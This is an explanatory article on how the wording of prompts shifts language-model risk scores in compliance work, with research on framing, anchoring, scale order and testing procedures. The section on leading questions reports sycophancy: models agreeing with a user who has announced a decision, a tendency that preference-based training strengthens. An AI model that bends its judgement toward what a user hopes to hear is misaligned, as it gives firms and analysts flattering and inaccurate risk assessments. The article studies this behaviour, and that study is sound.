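# Prompt Sensitivity in AI Risk Scoring and Compliance Decisions

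## How a language model produces a risk score and where the score goes

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model to give different answers when the wording of a request changes but its substance does not. It has become a practical concern in compliance work because companies, banks and public bodies now act on risk scores, the numbers or levels these models give when asked how risky a vendor, borrower, client or transaction is. If a firm's cut-off is 70 and a vendor scores 72 with one analyst's wording and 66 with a colleague's, the wording determines how the firm treats the vendor.

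A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. They then train it further on instructions and good replies, so that the probable continuation of a request is a useful answer. To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces a risk score the same way, without a table of risk weights. It outputs "72" because 72 was a probable continuation of all the text before it.

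### Putting the request together

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. In a scoring tool, the user might type one line of it, and the software adds the rest.

A hypothetical manufacturer uses a tool to score its vendors from 0 (no concern) to 100 (severe concern). Vendors that score 70 or above go to enhanced review, where an analyst traces the owners, asks for more documents and writes a recommendation. The others go through ordinary approval. The manufacturer wants to hire a customs broker that was founded four years ago and has its accounts in order. A holding company owns half of the broker, and the file does not name the holding company's owners. A local newspaper once reported that investigators had questioned a former director, but no charges followed. The prompt for this case might have six parts.

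| Part of the prompt | Who usually writes it | In the vendor tool |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions placed before every request | The software supplier or the firm; the user does not see it | "You assist a compliance team. Rely only on the file." |
| Task | The designer of the tool | Rate the overall risk of doing business with this vendor |
| Rubric: the criteria for the rating | The designer, often with the compliance department | Weigh ownership, sanctions, corruption and finances |
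| Scale | The designer | A whole number from 0 to 100, with 100 the most severe |
| Case file | The firm's databases, the vendor's own answers, press searches | Registry extract, questionnaire, accounts, newspaper article |
| User's question | The analyst or buyer | "Anything here that should stop us signing by Friday?" |

The task, rubric and scale normally sit in a prompt template, a fixed prompt with blank fields that the software fills in for each case. The model receives all six parts as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over what a user types, but the model still processes the facts and their phrasing together. The buyer's "by Friday" is part of the same calculation as the registry extract, so it can affect the score.

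The firm that relies on the score often controls little of this text. Radical Compliance's *Study Ranks AI Models on Compliance Tasks* points out that in many cases the firm's software supplier runs the language model, and the firm may have to insist on disclosure in the contract to learn which model it is or whether the supplier has switched to another. In Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026), 43% of companies used third-party compliance platforms with AI features, and about a third had built their own tools. Even tools built in-house usually run on another company's model. In Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial firms used internal workflows built on external models.

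### From the answer to an action

Once the prompt for the customs broker is complete, the model generates its reply token by token. Suppose that when it reaches the score, it assigns a probability of 30% to 72, 25% to 68 and smaller probabilities to other numbers. Most systems draw from these probabilities at random, so the same prompt can return 72 on one run and 68 on the next. Many tools also ask the model to give reasons before the score. Those reasons become part of the text the model uses to generate the score, so a high score is more likely if they open with the unnamed owners than if they open with the tidy accounts.

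A second program extracts the number. Designers make this easier by asking for a fixed format, with the score in a labelled field, but the model does not always follow it. If the reply puts the risk "between 65 and 75", the program needs a rule, such as taking the midpoint, taking the upper end, or running the request again. In this case the midpoint, 70, is just high enough to send the broker to enhanced review.

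The program then compares the number with the decision threshold, the score at which the firm treats a case differently. This comparison discards most of the information in the score. If the threshold is 70, vendors scoring 70 and 95 both go to enhanced review, but a vendor scoring 69 does not, even though no analyst could tell it apart from the one scoring 70.

The next step depends on the business. The manufacturer approves the broker or escalates the case to an analyst. A lender may refuse the loan. When a bank rates an alert about a suspicious payment, it closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who may report the client to the authorities. The score also stays in the record, where it can set the date of the next check. A reviewer who sees the 72 before opening the file may rely on it.

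### How a conventional scorecard differs

Firms scored risk long before language models existed, mostly with scorecards, which assign points to a fixed set of fields. A simple vendor scorecard might add 20 points for an undisclosed owner, 30 for a match on a sanctions list, 15 for registration in a country on the firm's high-risk list, 10 for fewer than five years in business and up to 25 for weak finances. The customs broker, whose country is not on the high-risk list, gets 20 + 10 = 30.

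Lenders usually derive the points statistically. In the standard method, logistic regression, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where p is the probability that the borrower defaults, each x is a field such as income or missed payments, and the lender chooses each weight b to fit the records of past borrowers. With the weights set, the same fields always give the same score. The formula has no x for the loan officer's question, so it makes no difference how anyone phrases it.

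Scorecards still require judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a holding company with unnamed shareholders counts as an "undisclosed owner", and two clerks may fill in that field differently. A scorecard also leaves out anything it has no field for, so the newspaper article about the former director adds nothing to the broker's 30 points. Firms turn to language models largely because these can process the article, the questionnaire and the contract as written. But a language model also processes its instructions as text, so their wording can affect the score.

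### Where organisations use AI for these tasks

Third-party due diligence, the checking of vendors, agents and partners before and during a business relationship, is the use closest to the invented example. *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (Jaeger, November 30, 2026) reports a survey for the trade publication Compliance Week in which more than half of the organisations used AI in this work, but only 38% tracked how their own third parties use or govern AI. KPMG, which sells services in this field, surveyed 851 managers and executives across industries in 2025 for *Achieving resilience in third-party risk management* (2026). Between 50% and 58% said they used AI in managing third-party risk, but only 22% found it "very effective" and 40% "somewhat effective".

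KPMG also observes that companies with tens of thousands of vendors try to screen them all, though perhaps only 10 to 20 percent pose risks that warrant a closer look. A score that correctly picked out those vendors would save a great deal of labour, and software suppliers sell their products on that basis. *Diligent Introduces Third-Party Risk Intel, Turning Due Diligence into Decision-Ready Intelligence* (Gingrich-Hadley, 2026) gives the seller's own figure for the saving, up to 80% of the time that third-party reviews take.

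Compliance Week and konaAI, a seller of compliance software, surveyed 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit, about 30% of them in financial services. More than 83% reported that their organisation uses AI, and nearly 40% said it has deployed AI for risk assessment and monitoring. About a quarter had strong governance in place. 42% trusted the outputs of AI tools, and 48% were neutral. *Compliance spend on AI rising, but fears about accuracy, reliability remain* (Hodge, 2026) describes organisations that are raising their budgets for AI in compliance and due diligence, while many remain wary of what it produces.

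In finance the main uses are credit, fraud and money laundering. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations, among them 203 fintechs, 149 traditional financial institutions and 130 central banks and other regulators. Of the financial firms, 57% had AI for fraud detection at the pilot stage or beyond, and 54% for credit risk modelling. Public bodies use it too, since 27% of the regulators were piloting or had deployed AI in supervising firms' controls against money laundering and terrorist financing. In the United Kingdom, adoption among financial firms stands at 86%, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, an account of the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers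 and markets.)

Two other uses have the same structure. Payment companies rate the merchants whose card payments they process on the risk of fraud and of customers reclaiming their money. Employers rate internal reports of misconduct by how serious and urgent they look. EQS, a Munich company that sells compliance software, tests language models on tasks that include analyzing such reports.

These figures are an upper bound on the use of language models for scoring, and probably well above the actual rate. The Cambridge figures count AI of every kind, including statistical credit risk models that involve no prompt. "Using AI in due diligence" can mean having a model summarise a press article while a person assigns the score. The Compliance Week and konaAI survey comes closest to measuring language model use, because 90% of its AI-using organisations had deployed generative tools such as ChatGPT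 or Claude. But only 51% ticked "large language models", which both products run on, so respondents' own labels may be unreliable.

### Prompt sensitivity, inaccuracy and chance

At a November 2026 summit on third-party risk, panelists warned that AI's randomness and bias can undermine due diligence, as Compliance Week's *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* (2026) reported. Complaints of this sort run together several faults that have different causes and different remedies. It helps to write the score as

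s = f(x, w, r)

where x stands for the facts of the case, w for the wording of the prompt and r for the random draw of tokens. A scorecard is simply s = g(x).

Inaccuracy is the distance between the score and the right answer, or the best available substitute, such as a score that experienced analysts have agreed on. Random variation is the spread of scores when x and w stay fixed and only r changes. A tester measures it with a repeat control, which means running the identical prompt several times. Prompt sensitivity is how much the output changes across wording variants, which are versions of the prompt that keep the facts and the task but change the words, the order or the format.

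Suppose the manufacturer's analysts have agreed that the customs broker deserves a 60 and keep the file as a reference case for retesting the tool. Five runs with one wording give 65, 66, 67, 68 and 69. Five runs with another give 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75. The averages are 67 and 73, so the tool is inaccurate by 7 points under the first wording and by 13 under the second. Random variation spans 4 points in each set. The 6-point difference between the averages reflects prompt sensitivity, and it changes the decision in this case because every run of the first wording leads to ordinary approval and every run of the second leads to enhanced review. The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes when only the wording changes.

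The three faults can occur separately. A tool that gave every vendor a 50 would have no random variation or prompt sensitivity, but it would be useless. A firm can remove most of the randomness in some models by having the software always choose the most probable token, but different wordings of the prompt will still produce different scores. The results may even look more trustworthy, because repeating the same prompt will give the same score.

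Most published tests of models on compliance work measure accuracy. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models judge whether an AI system complies with the European Union's AI Act, using 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems. The benchmark closest to everyday compliance work comes from EQS and the Berufsverband der Compliance Manager, a German association of compliance officers. It has 120 tasks in ten areas, including risk assessment, investigations and reporting, and compliance professionals judge the open-ended answers. In the first edition, published in October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of six models, at 86.7%. The second edition (EQS, 2026) added four newer models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led with 87.6%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 87.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 86.1%. The top score rose by less than a point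 in seven months, although scores on open-ended tasks such as drafting reports improved by as much as 17 or 18 points.

GPT-5.4 also scored above 90% on each of the four steps in a simulated conflict-of-interest process: classifying the disclosure, assessing its risk, routing it for review and proposing mitigation. EQS did not run the steps as a connected chain, but a risk score is usually produced in the middle of one. If each step were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, all four would be right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This is a rough estimate, because benchmark scores are not quite probabilities of being right.

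Models can also differ widely even when average accuracy is high. In *Where in the Loop?*, an account of the first edition, Holmes (2025), EQS's director of compliance and ethics strategy, reported accuracy above 90% on rule-based work such as ranking risks. On data analysis, the best model scored 88% and the worst 28%, from which Holmes inferred that two systems could reach entirely different conclusions about the same disclosure. This gap is between models given the same request, whereas prompt sensitivity is variation within one model when the request changes. A score of 87% on tasks in one wording does not show what the model would have scored in another. Holmes did observe, however, that the strongest models did best when the tasks and prompts were clear, structured and gave context.

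The definition of prompt sensitivity is imprecise about which wordings *ought* to give the same answer. "Rate this vendor's risk" and "Rate the risk posed by this vendor" clearly ought to. "List the worst things that could go wrong with this vendor" is a different task, so a more negative reply to it is not an error. The buyer's question about signing by Friday falls between the two. It asks for something slightly different from a rating, but the tool still applies the same rubric to the same file, and the buyer's deadline doesn't make the broker's owners any easier to identify. For scoring purposes, the question therefore counts as a change of wording, and the score should stay the same.

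## How wording changes the score

A change in the prompt changes the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible scores. On a five-level scale, the average score over many runs is the expected score:

expected score = Σ k × P(k | case, prompt)

Here k runs from 1 to 5, and P(k | case, prompt) is the probability of level k given the facts of the case and the wording around them.

Suppose the manufacturer's tool rates the customs broker from 1 (negligible risk) to 5 (severe risk), and an analyst tries two requests on the same file. The probabilities are invented.

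| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score | Chance of a 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rate this vendor's risk." | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 30% |
| "Rate this vendor's risk and flag any concerns." | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.48 | 50% |

For the neutral request, the sum is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.05. The added phrase raises the expected score by less than half a level, but it makes a 4 or 5 much more likely. If the software always took the most probable level, the neutral request would return a 3 every time. With the longer request, 3 and 4 are tied at 0.38, so almost any further change to the prompt could make the software return a 4.

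Researchers have studied many such changes. The table sorts them into six groups, roughly by how much information the changed words might carry.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase and format | "Rate this vendor's risk from 1 to 5." | "On a scale of 1 to 5, how risky is this vendor?" |
| Wording and order of the scale | Levels listed from 1, negligible, to 5, severe | Levels listed from 5, severe, to 1, negligible |
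| Gain or loss framing | "Customs cleared 94% of its shipments without a query." | "Customs queried 6% of its shipments." |
| Irrelevant numbers and associations | "List the main concerns, then rate the vendor." | "List the five main concerns, then rate the vendor." |
| Leading questions | "Is this vendor low-risk?" | "I've settled on this vendor. Is it low-risk?" |
| Cautious or aggressive tone | "Rate it as a reviewer who cannot afford a loss." | "Rate it as a reviewer who backs bold bets." |

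### Paraphrase and format

Inside a model, a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which each layer of the network transforms until the last layer turns it into probabilities for the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used a standard approximation from calculus, the first-order Taylor expansion, to link a change of wording to a change in those probabilities:

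|Δ log P| ≤ ‖∇ log P‖ × ‖Δh‖ (approximately)

Δh is the difference between the hidden states that the two wordings produce. The gradient, ∇ log P, measures how steeply the log probability changes with the hidden state. If two prompts with the same meaning produced nearly the same hidden state, the right-hand side would be small and the answers would have to agree. Most layers of an image classifier do something similar, bringing the hidden states for pictures of the same kind of object closer together. In the language models, equivalent prompts moved apart instead. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between them grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

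The change can be small even when its upper bound is high. But when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell, so the distance is at least part of the cause. All their models were small, with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

Reordering the words moved the hidden state further than swapping in a synonym. Typing errors moved it further than stray spaces and punctuation, which moved it further than paraphrasing a few words. Typing errors break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, so a badly scanned questionnaire may change a score more than a rephrased instruction would.

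Liu and Chu also compared 12 prompt templates across sets of 500 questions. In all but two models, the template explained more of the variation in the logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities, than the question did. This comparison probably overstates how much the template would matter relative to the vendor in a scoring tool. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so some of the template's influence may not affect the answer.

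In *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024) studied which privacy norms models had absorbed. They asked seven models to rate, on a five-point scale, how acceptable it was for a device such as a fitness tracker to share particular data with a particular recipient. ChatGPT wrote ten paraphrases of the question. The software always took the most probable token, so chance had little effect. Ratings of the same situation varied considerably across paraphrases in every model except GPT-4o-mini, and reordering the scale changed the answers of all seven. The researchers kept only the situations for which a majority of the wordings produced the same rating.

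Liu and Chu infer that wording matters because a model has to learn each wording separately during training and fits some better than others. Their measurements are consistent with this, but they did not trace the effect to particular training data.

### The wording and order of the scale

A model that picks a level from a written rubric is answering a multiple-choice question, and it may favour an option because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models with ten orderings of a five-level rubric, arranged so that each level appeared in each position twice. A model with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last-listed level 31.4% of the time and the first-listed level 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first (27.8%) over the last (16.8%).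 GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% throughout.

A vendor tool that lists "severe" last could therefore push scores up with one model and down with another. When one prompt asked for ratings on several criteria, rearranging the criteria also shifted the ratings, so a broker's finances might score differently depending on whether the rubric puts them before or after the broker's ownership. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adds that the labels of the levels (numbers, letters or Roman numerals) and the inclusion of a reference answer can shift scores.

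Nobody has established why models have these preferences. Xu and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and found opposite preferences, so the layout alone cannot be responsible. The difference must come from how developers built and trained the models. One plausible guess is that the models picked up a habit from exam questions in their training data.

### Gain or loss framing

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by stating the same fact as a gain or as a loss. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in people in 1981. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, measured it in models' risk scores. They built 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal claims, and set the chance of a good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. One version of each scenario stated the chance of success, and another stated the matching chance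 of failure. Seven models returned a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) and a risk score from 1 to 5.

The loss wording raised the average risk score in all seven models, by 0.285 points overall. The increase was largest, at 0.535 points, when the chance of success was 20%, and fell to 0.109 when it was 80%. The 0.43-point shift in the invented example is therefore large but plausible. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, almost always into or out of "uncertain". It switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. Chance explains little of this, because in a repeat control on three of the models, identical prompts gave different recommendations in 7.1% of comparisons, against 34.3% when the frame differed.

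Framing has a larger effect when the model has to choose between a certain and a risky option. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested models on choices such as one between a programme that saves 200 of 600 people for certain and another with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the text described deaths or losses. When the models could open up to four cards with details of the two options, GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so GPT-4.1's gap may have shrunk partly because the case for the safe option was stronger. A full case file may therefore weaken the framing effect in some models, but a firm cannot assume that it will.

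Explanations for this effect are largely conjecture. Models may have learned the human pattern from human writing, or they may have seen the classic problems in training, which Chandramouli and Gernand could not check. People may also tend to quote the failure rate when they think the odds are poor, which would make a negative verdict the more likely continuation. Instruction tuning, the later training on instructions and good replies, may strengthen the effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models were sometimes more sensitive to the frame. Training a model to reason before answering may reduce the effect. Chandramouli and Gernand summarise a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models responded to the frame and reasoning models did not. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both capable of long reasoning, still changed their recommendation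 in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' cases.

### Irrelevant numbers and associations

People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even a meaningless one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For a scoring tool, the obvious anchor is an earlier rating left in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower in this condition. GPT-4.1's scores dropped by 0.41 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71.

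The researchers measured GPT-4.1's probabilities for the first digit of the score on one creative-writing task, chosen because the effect was strong. Without the extra lines, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With them, "4" had nearly all of the probability. This shift is like the one in the invented table, but much larger. Prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect on this task, so the model may have responded to being told that the text had already failed once, rather than to the number. On a summarisation task, however, a higher prior score was associated with a higher new one. The design cannot fully separate the effect of the number from that of the lines around it.

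Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect on real compliance labels. GPT-4.1 classified 219 marketing messages with 76.3% accuracy on its own and 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier check. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that a number in the instruction also changes how many errors a model finds in a text. This suggests that "list the five main concerns" may yield about five concerns whether the file supports two or nine.

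In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the influence of irrelevant numbers through the internal connections of Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found this influence in both instruction-tuned models and base models, which have had no instruction tuning, so tuning cannot be its only source. Tuning did appear to change which connections mattered most.

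Associations without numbers can have a similar influence. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, ran an investment game with eight GPT models. In each round, the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A "good" stock paid $10 three times out of four and a "bad" one paid it one time out of four, and the model had to infer the stock's type from past payments. If p is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payment is 10p − 5 dollars, so a player who wants the most money should buy it only when p is above 0.8. After two payments of $10 and one of −$10, for example, the correct value of p is 0.75, so the stock is worth $2.50 on average and the bond is the better choice.

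Before each choice, the models saw a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. The instructions said the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Even so, the models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after the most positive pictures than after the most negative ones. Their stated probabilities that the stock was good hardly moved, and averaged 49% against a correct average of 50%. If the same happens in compliance work, a firm that checks only a model's stated probabilities could miss a shift in its recommendations.

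The cues were pictures, not wording, but the recollection the model wrote about each picture stayed in the conversation. For the same picture, a more cheerful recollection went with more stock choices, which makes the finding more relevant to scoring tools that ask for reasons before the score. Zheng also found that stated probabilities did shift when the models were asked for them directly after the picture, so the cue could affect their beliefs too. GPT-5 models were less affected than older ones.

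Zheng's further experiments give unusually direct evidence that the mood of training text affects how much risk a model takes. Versions of GPT-4o-mini trained further on invented good financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for versions trained on invented bad news. The effect also appeared with restaurant reviews, which have nothing to do with investing. Versions trained on cheerful reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for versions trained on hostile ones.

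### Leading questions and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view the user appears to hold. A buyer who asks whether anything in a broker's file "should stop us signing by Friday" reveals that they hope the answer is no. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher when users made statements than when they asked questions, and higher still when they wrote in the first person.

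The effect of a hint's wording is hard to predict. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) put 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models, asking about both options each time to cancel out the models' own preferences. The models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. Agreement fell to 41% with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and rose to 68% when the sentence ended with "maybe?" instead. Stating the preference first ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by 24 points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models resist "right?" but still agree with a user who has announced a decision. A firm that tests its tool only with "This vendor is fine, right?" could therefore wrongly conclude that the tool resists pressure. However, cat names have no correct answer, and a case file with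 missing owners gives a model more reason to disagree.

Here training is clearly part of the cause. Parikh ran the same questions on four families of open models whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. None of the base models agreed measurably more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but all four families did after later training. Agreement with a stated preference also rose in every family. In one, OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect rose from 19 to 42 points at the stage that uses pairs of answers with the better one marked. A likely reason is that people mark agreeable answers as better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of such data from Anthropic, in which human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

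Less is known about what happens between those ratings and the finished model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well on a learned imitation of human ratings. It says the earlier evidence is mostly observational and can't show whether the imitation, the learning procedure or the two together strengthen sycophancy. The cause of the resistance to "right?" is also unknown, and none of the open models Parikh tested developed it at any stage.

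### Cautious and aggressive prompts

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six open models a 13-question survey that financial planners use to measure how much risk a client will tolerate. One question offers choices ranging from $1,000 in cash to a 5% chance of $100,000. A total score of 33 or more means high tolerance, and 18 or less means low. The researchers used direct, aggressive and cautious prompts, with five phrasings of each to average out the effect of particular words, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

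| Model | Direct | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 27.84 | 33.32 | 24.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.92 | 31.40 | 21.48 |

Under the direct prompts, all six models scored as average. The other prompts moved every model's score in the expected direction, and the two instruction-tuned models moved most. Scores under the aggressive and cautious prompts differed by about 10 points for the base Llama model and 27 for its tuned version. The larger difference fits with instruction tuning, which trains models to follow prompts, but the researchers also used a different prompt format for the tuned models.

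"Tone" is a slightly misleading name for what changed. One aggressive prompt began "You are role-playing as a young, aggressive trader", and a cautious one described a retiree who could not afford any losses. These prompts tell the model to adopt a particular attitude to risk, and a model that ignored them would be failing at its task. The survey also measures how much risk the model would take itself, not how it rates other people's risk. A model told to be cautious would probably also give the customs broker a higher risk score, but the study does not test this, or what happens when an analyst merely sounds worried.

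### When a change in wording should change the score

A score should change when new wording adds a fact about the case, as in "The holding company has now named its owners", or changes the criteria the firm wants the tool to apply, as in "Ignore unnamed owners with less than a 10% stake". A stated risk appetite is also a legitimate criterion, provided the firm has adopted it. The score should not change because of a synonym, a reversed list or a number left over from another task, since none of these adds a relevant fact or criterion.

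A firm can legitimately be cautious, but if it lowers its decision threshold from 70 to 60 and also tells the model to rate conservatively, it counts that caution twice and will send more vendors to review than it intended. If the firm applies its risk appetite only through the threshold, the score still describes only the vendor.

Other cases are open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues accept that advice may reasonably vary when a scenario leaves out the user's preferences or circumstances, and a person who is told a failure rate might reasonably treat that wording as a hint. In a scoring tool, the hint is weak evidence because the wording may only reflect how a database labels its fields. An earlier rating is harder to dismiss. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the earlier ratings at random without telling the models, but in a real compliance department, last year's score summarizes someone's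 work on the file. Whether to include it in the prompt depends on whether the firm wants an updated rating or an independent second opinion.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that many sycophancy studies used subjective or contestable questions, on which deferring to the user may make sense. It also argues that a shift towards the user's opinion means little unless we know whether that opinion and the model's first answer were right. Vendor risk is often contestable, and an analyst who has visited the broker may know more than the file contains. But the analyst can write down what the visit revealed, which gives the model facts to weigh that "I've settled on this vendor" does not.

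"Flag any concerns" is the hardest case. An analyst who types it could be asking for a list to go with the rating, in which case the expected score should stay at 3.05. The analyst could also mean that the firm would rather have a false alarm than miss a problem, and then 3.48 may be what the firm wants. A firm with that preference can put the phrase in the prompt template so that it applies to every vendor, not just when an analyst happens to type it.

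## How to test a scoring system for prompt sensitivity

A firm can measure prompt sensitivity in its scoring tool by running the same case files through it under several wordings of the prompt and comparing the scores. This comparison can easily mislead, because scores also vary by chance and prompts that look equivalent may describe different tasks. Much of the procedure below guards against these problems.

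Before testing, the firm should write down how much sensitivity it will accept. For the vendor tool, the limit might be that no rewording moves the average score by more than 2 points, and that rewording changes the decision for at most 3% of vendors beyond those changed by chance. A firm that waits for the results will be tempted to pick a limit the tool has already met. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested how consistently 25 language models judge texts. They set their threshold for a meaningful effect only after seeing the first model's results, and they warn readers about this. The firm should also name its main comparison in advance, because five wordings make ten pairs, and one of ten comparisons can easily look significant by chance.

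### Choosing the case files

The test should use real files, with the missing pages and badly scanned questionnaires that the tool handles every day. Most should be a random sample of past cases, so that the results describe the firm's actual vendors. The firm then adds files with scores near the threshold, where a small shift in score can change the decision. A vendor that scores 20 will stay below 70 under any reasonable wording, so the firm would learn little about borderline cases from a sample full of such vendors.

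The extra files near the threshold distort the overall flip rate unless the firm corrects for them. Suppose half the test files are near the threshold and 30% of those flip, compared with 2% of the rest. The raw flip rate is 16%. If only a tenth of the firm's vendors are near the threshold, the rate for the whole portfolio is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%.

Analysts should pick the borderline files by their own judgement of the risk. The tool's last score is a poor guide, because several points of a score of 69 may come from the current prompt wording or from chance.

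### Writing the wordings and agreeing that they match

One variant should be the current prompt. The others should change things that vary in practice or that the designer chose arbitrarily, such as the order of the levels, the output format or how the analyst words the request. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, suggests six to ten wordings. It warns that wordings that alter the rubric inflate the measured sensitivity and that near-identical ones hide it.

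A single faulty prompt can dominate the results. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions under five prompts, one of which didn't tell them to answer with a letter. That prompt produced many incomplete replies. If Messing had counted these as wrong answers, prompt wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance in estimated accuracy. Without the faulty prompt, it accounted for 2.7%. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark, in which one prompt reversed the meaning of yes and no and made every model look less consistent than it was.

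Somebody therefore has to decide whether two prompts ask for the same thing. There is no universal way to measure the distance in meaning between prompts (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, 2026), so researchers often ask people to judge. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of paraphrased questions, and agreement that the meaning was the same exceeded 92% on every dataset. Those were mathematical and factual questions, where a change of meaning is fairly easy to spot.

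With instructions to rate something, there is more room for doubt about whether two prompts are equivalent. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated how far pairs of prompts set the same evaluation task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. The researchers call this highly equivalent, but some of the disagreement they measured may have come from real differences between the tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues had no independent check of their final prompts. Language models approved every pair, but the team disregards this result because the check drew on the program that had generated the prompts.

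In a firm, the compliance officers who own the rubric are better placed than the designer of the variants or the tool's supplier to judge whether two prompts set the same task. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm the wordings before the test begins. Each could separately consider whether any file could deserve a different score under the second prompt than under the first. If either expert can describe such a file, as one probably could for "Flag any concerns", the second prompt sets a different task and belongs in a different test.

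### Running every file under every wording

Each file then goes through the tool several times under each wording, and these runs serve as the repeat control. Every wording gets the same files, so differences between vendors cannot explain a difference in scores between wordings.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) shows how results can mislead without repeat runs of an identical prompt. When the researchers reworded the safety policies that models were applying to texts, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts, which made it look like the least stable model in the study. But it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same. The excess of 1.1 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance. In other models, nearly every change came from the rewording. Moving a policy's exceptions from the individual clauses to a section at the front changed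 up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate in repeat runs.

The identical prompts ran at temperature zero. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. The computers that run a model can still introduce small differences, so a firm needs the repeats even at temperature zero.

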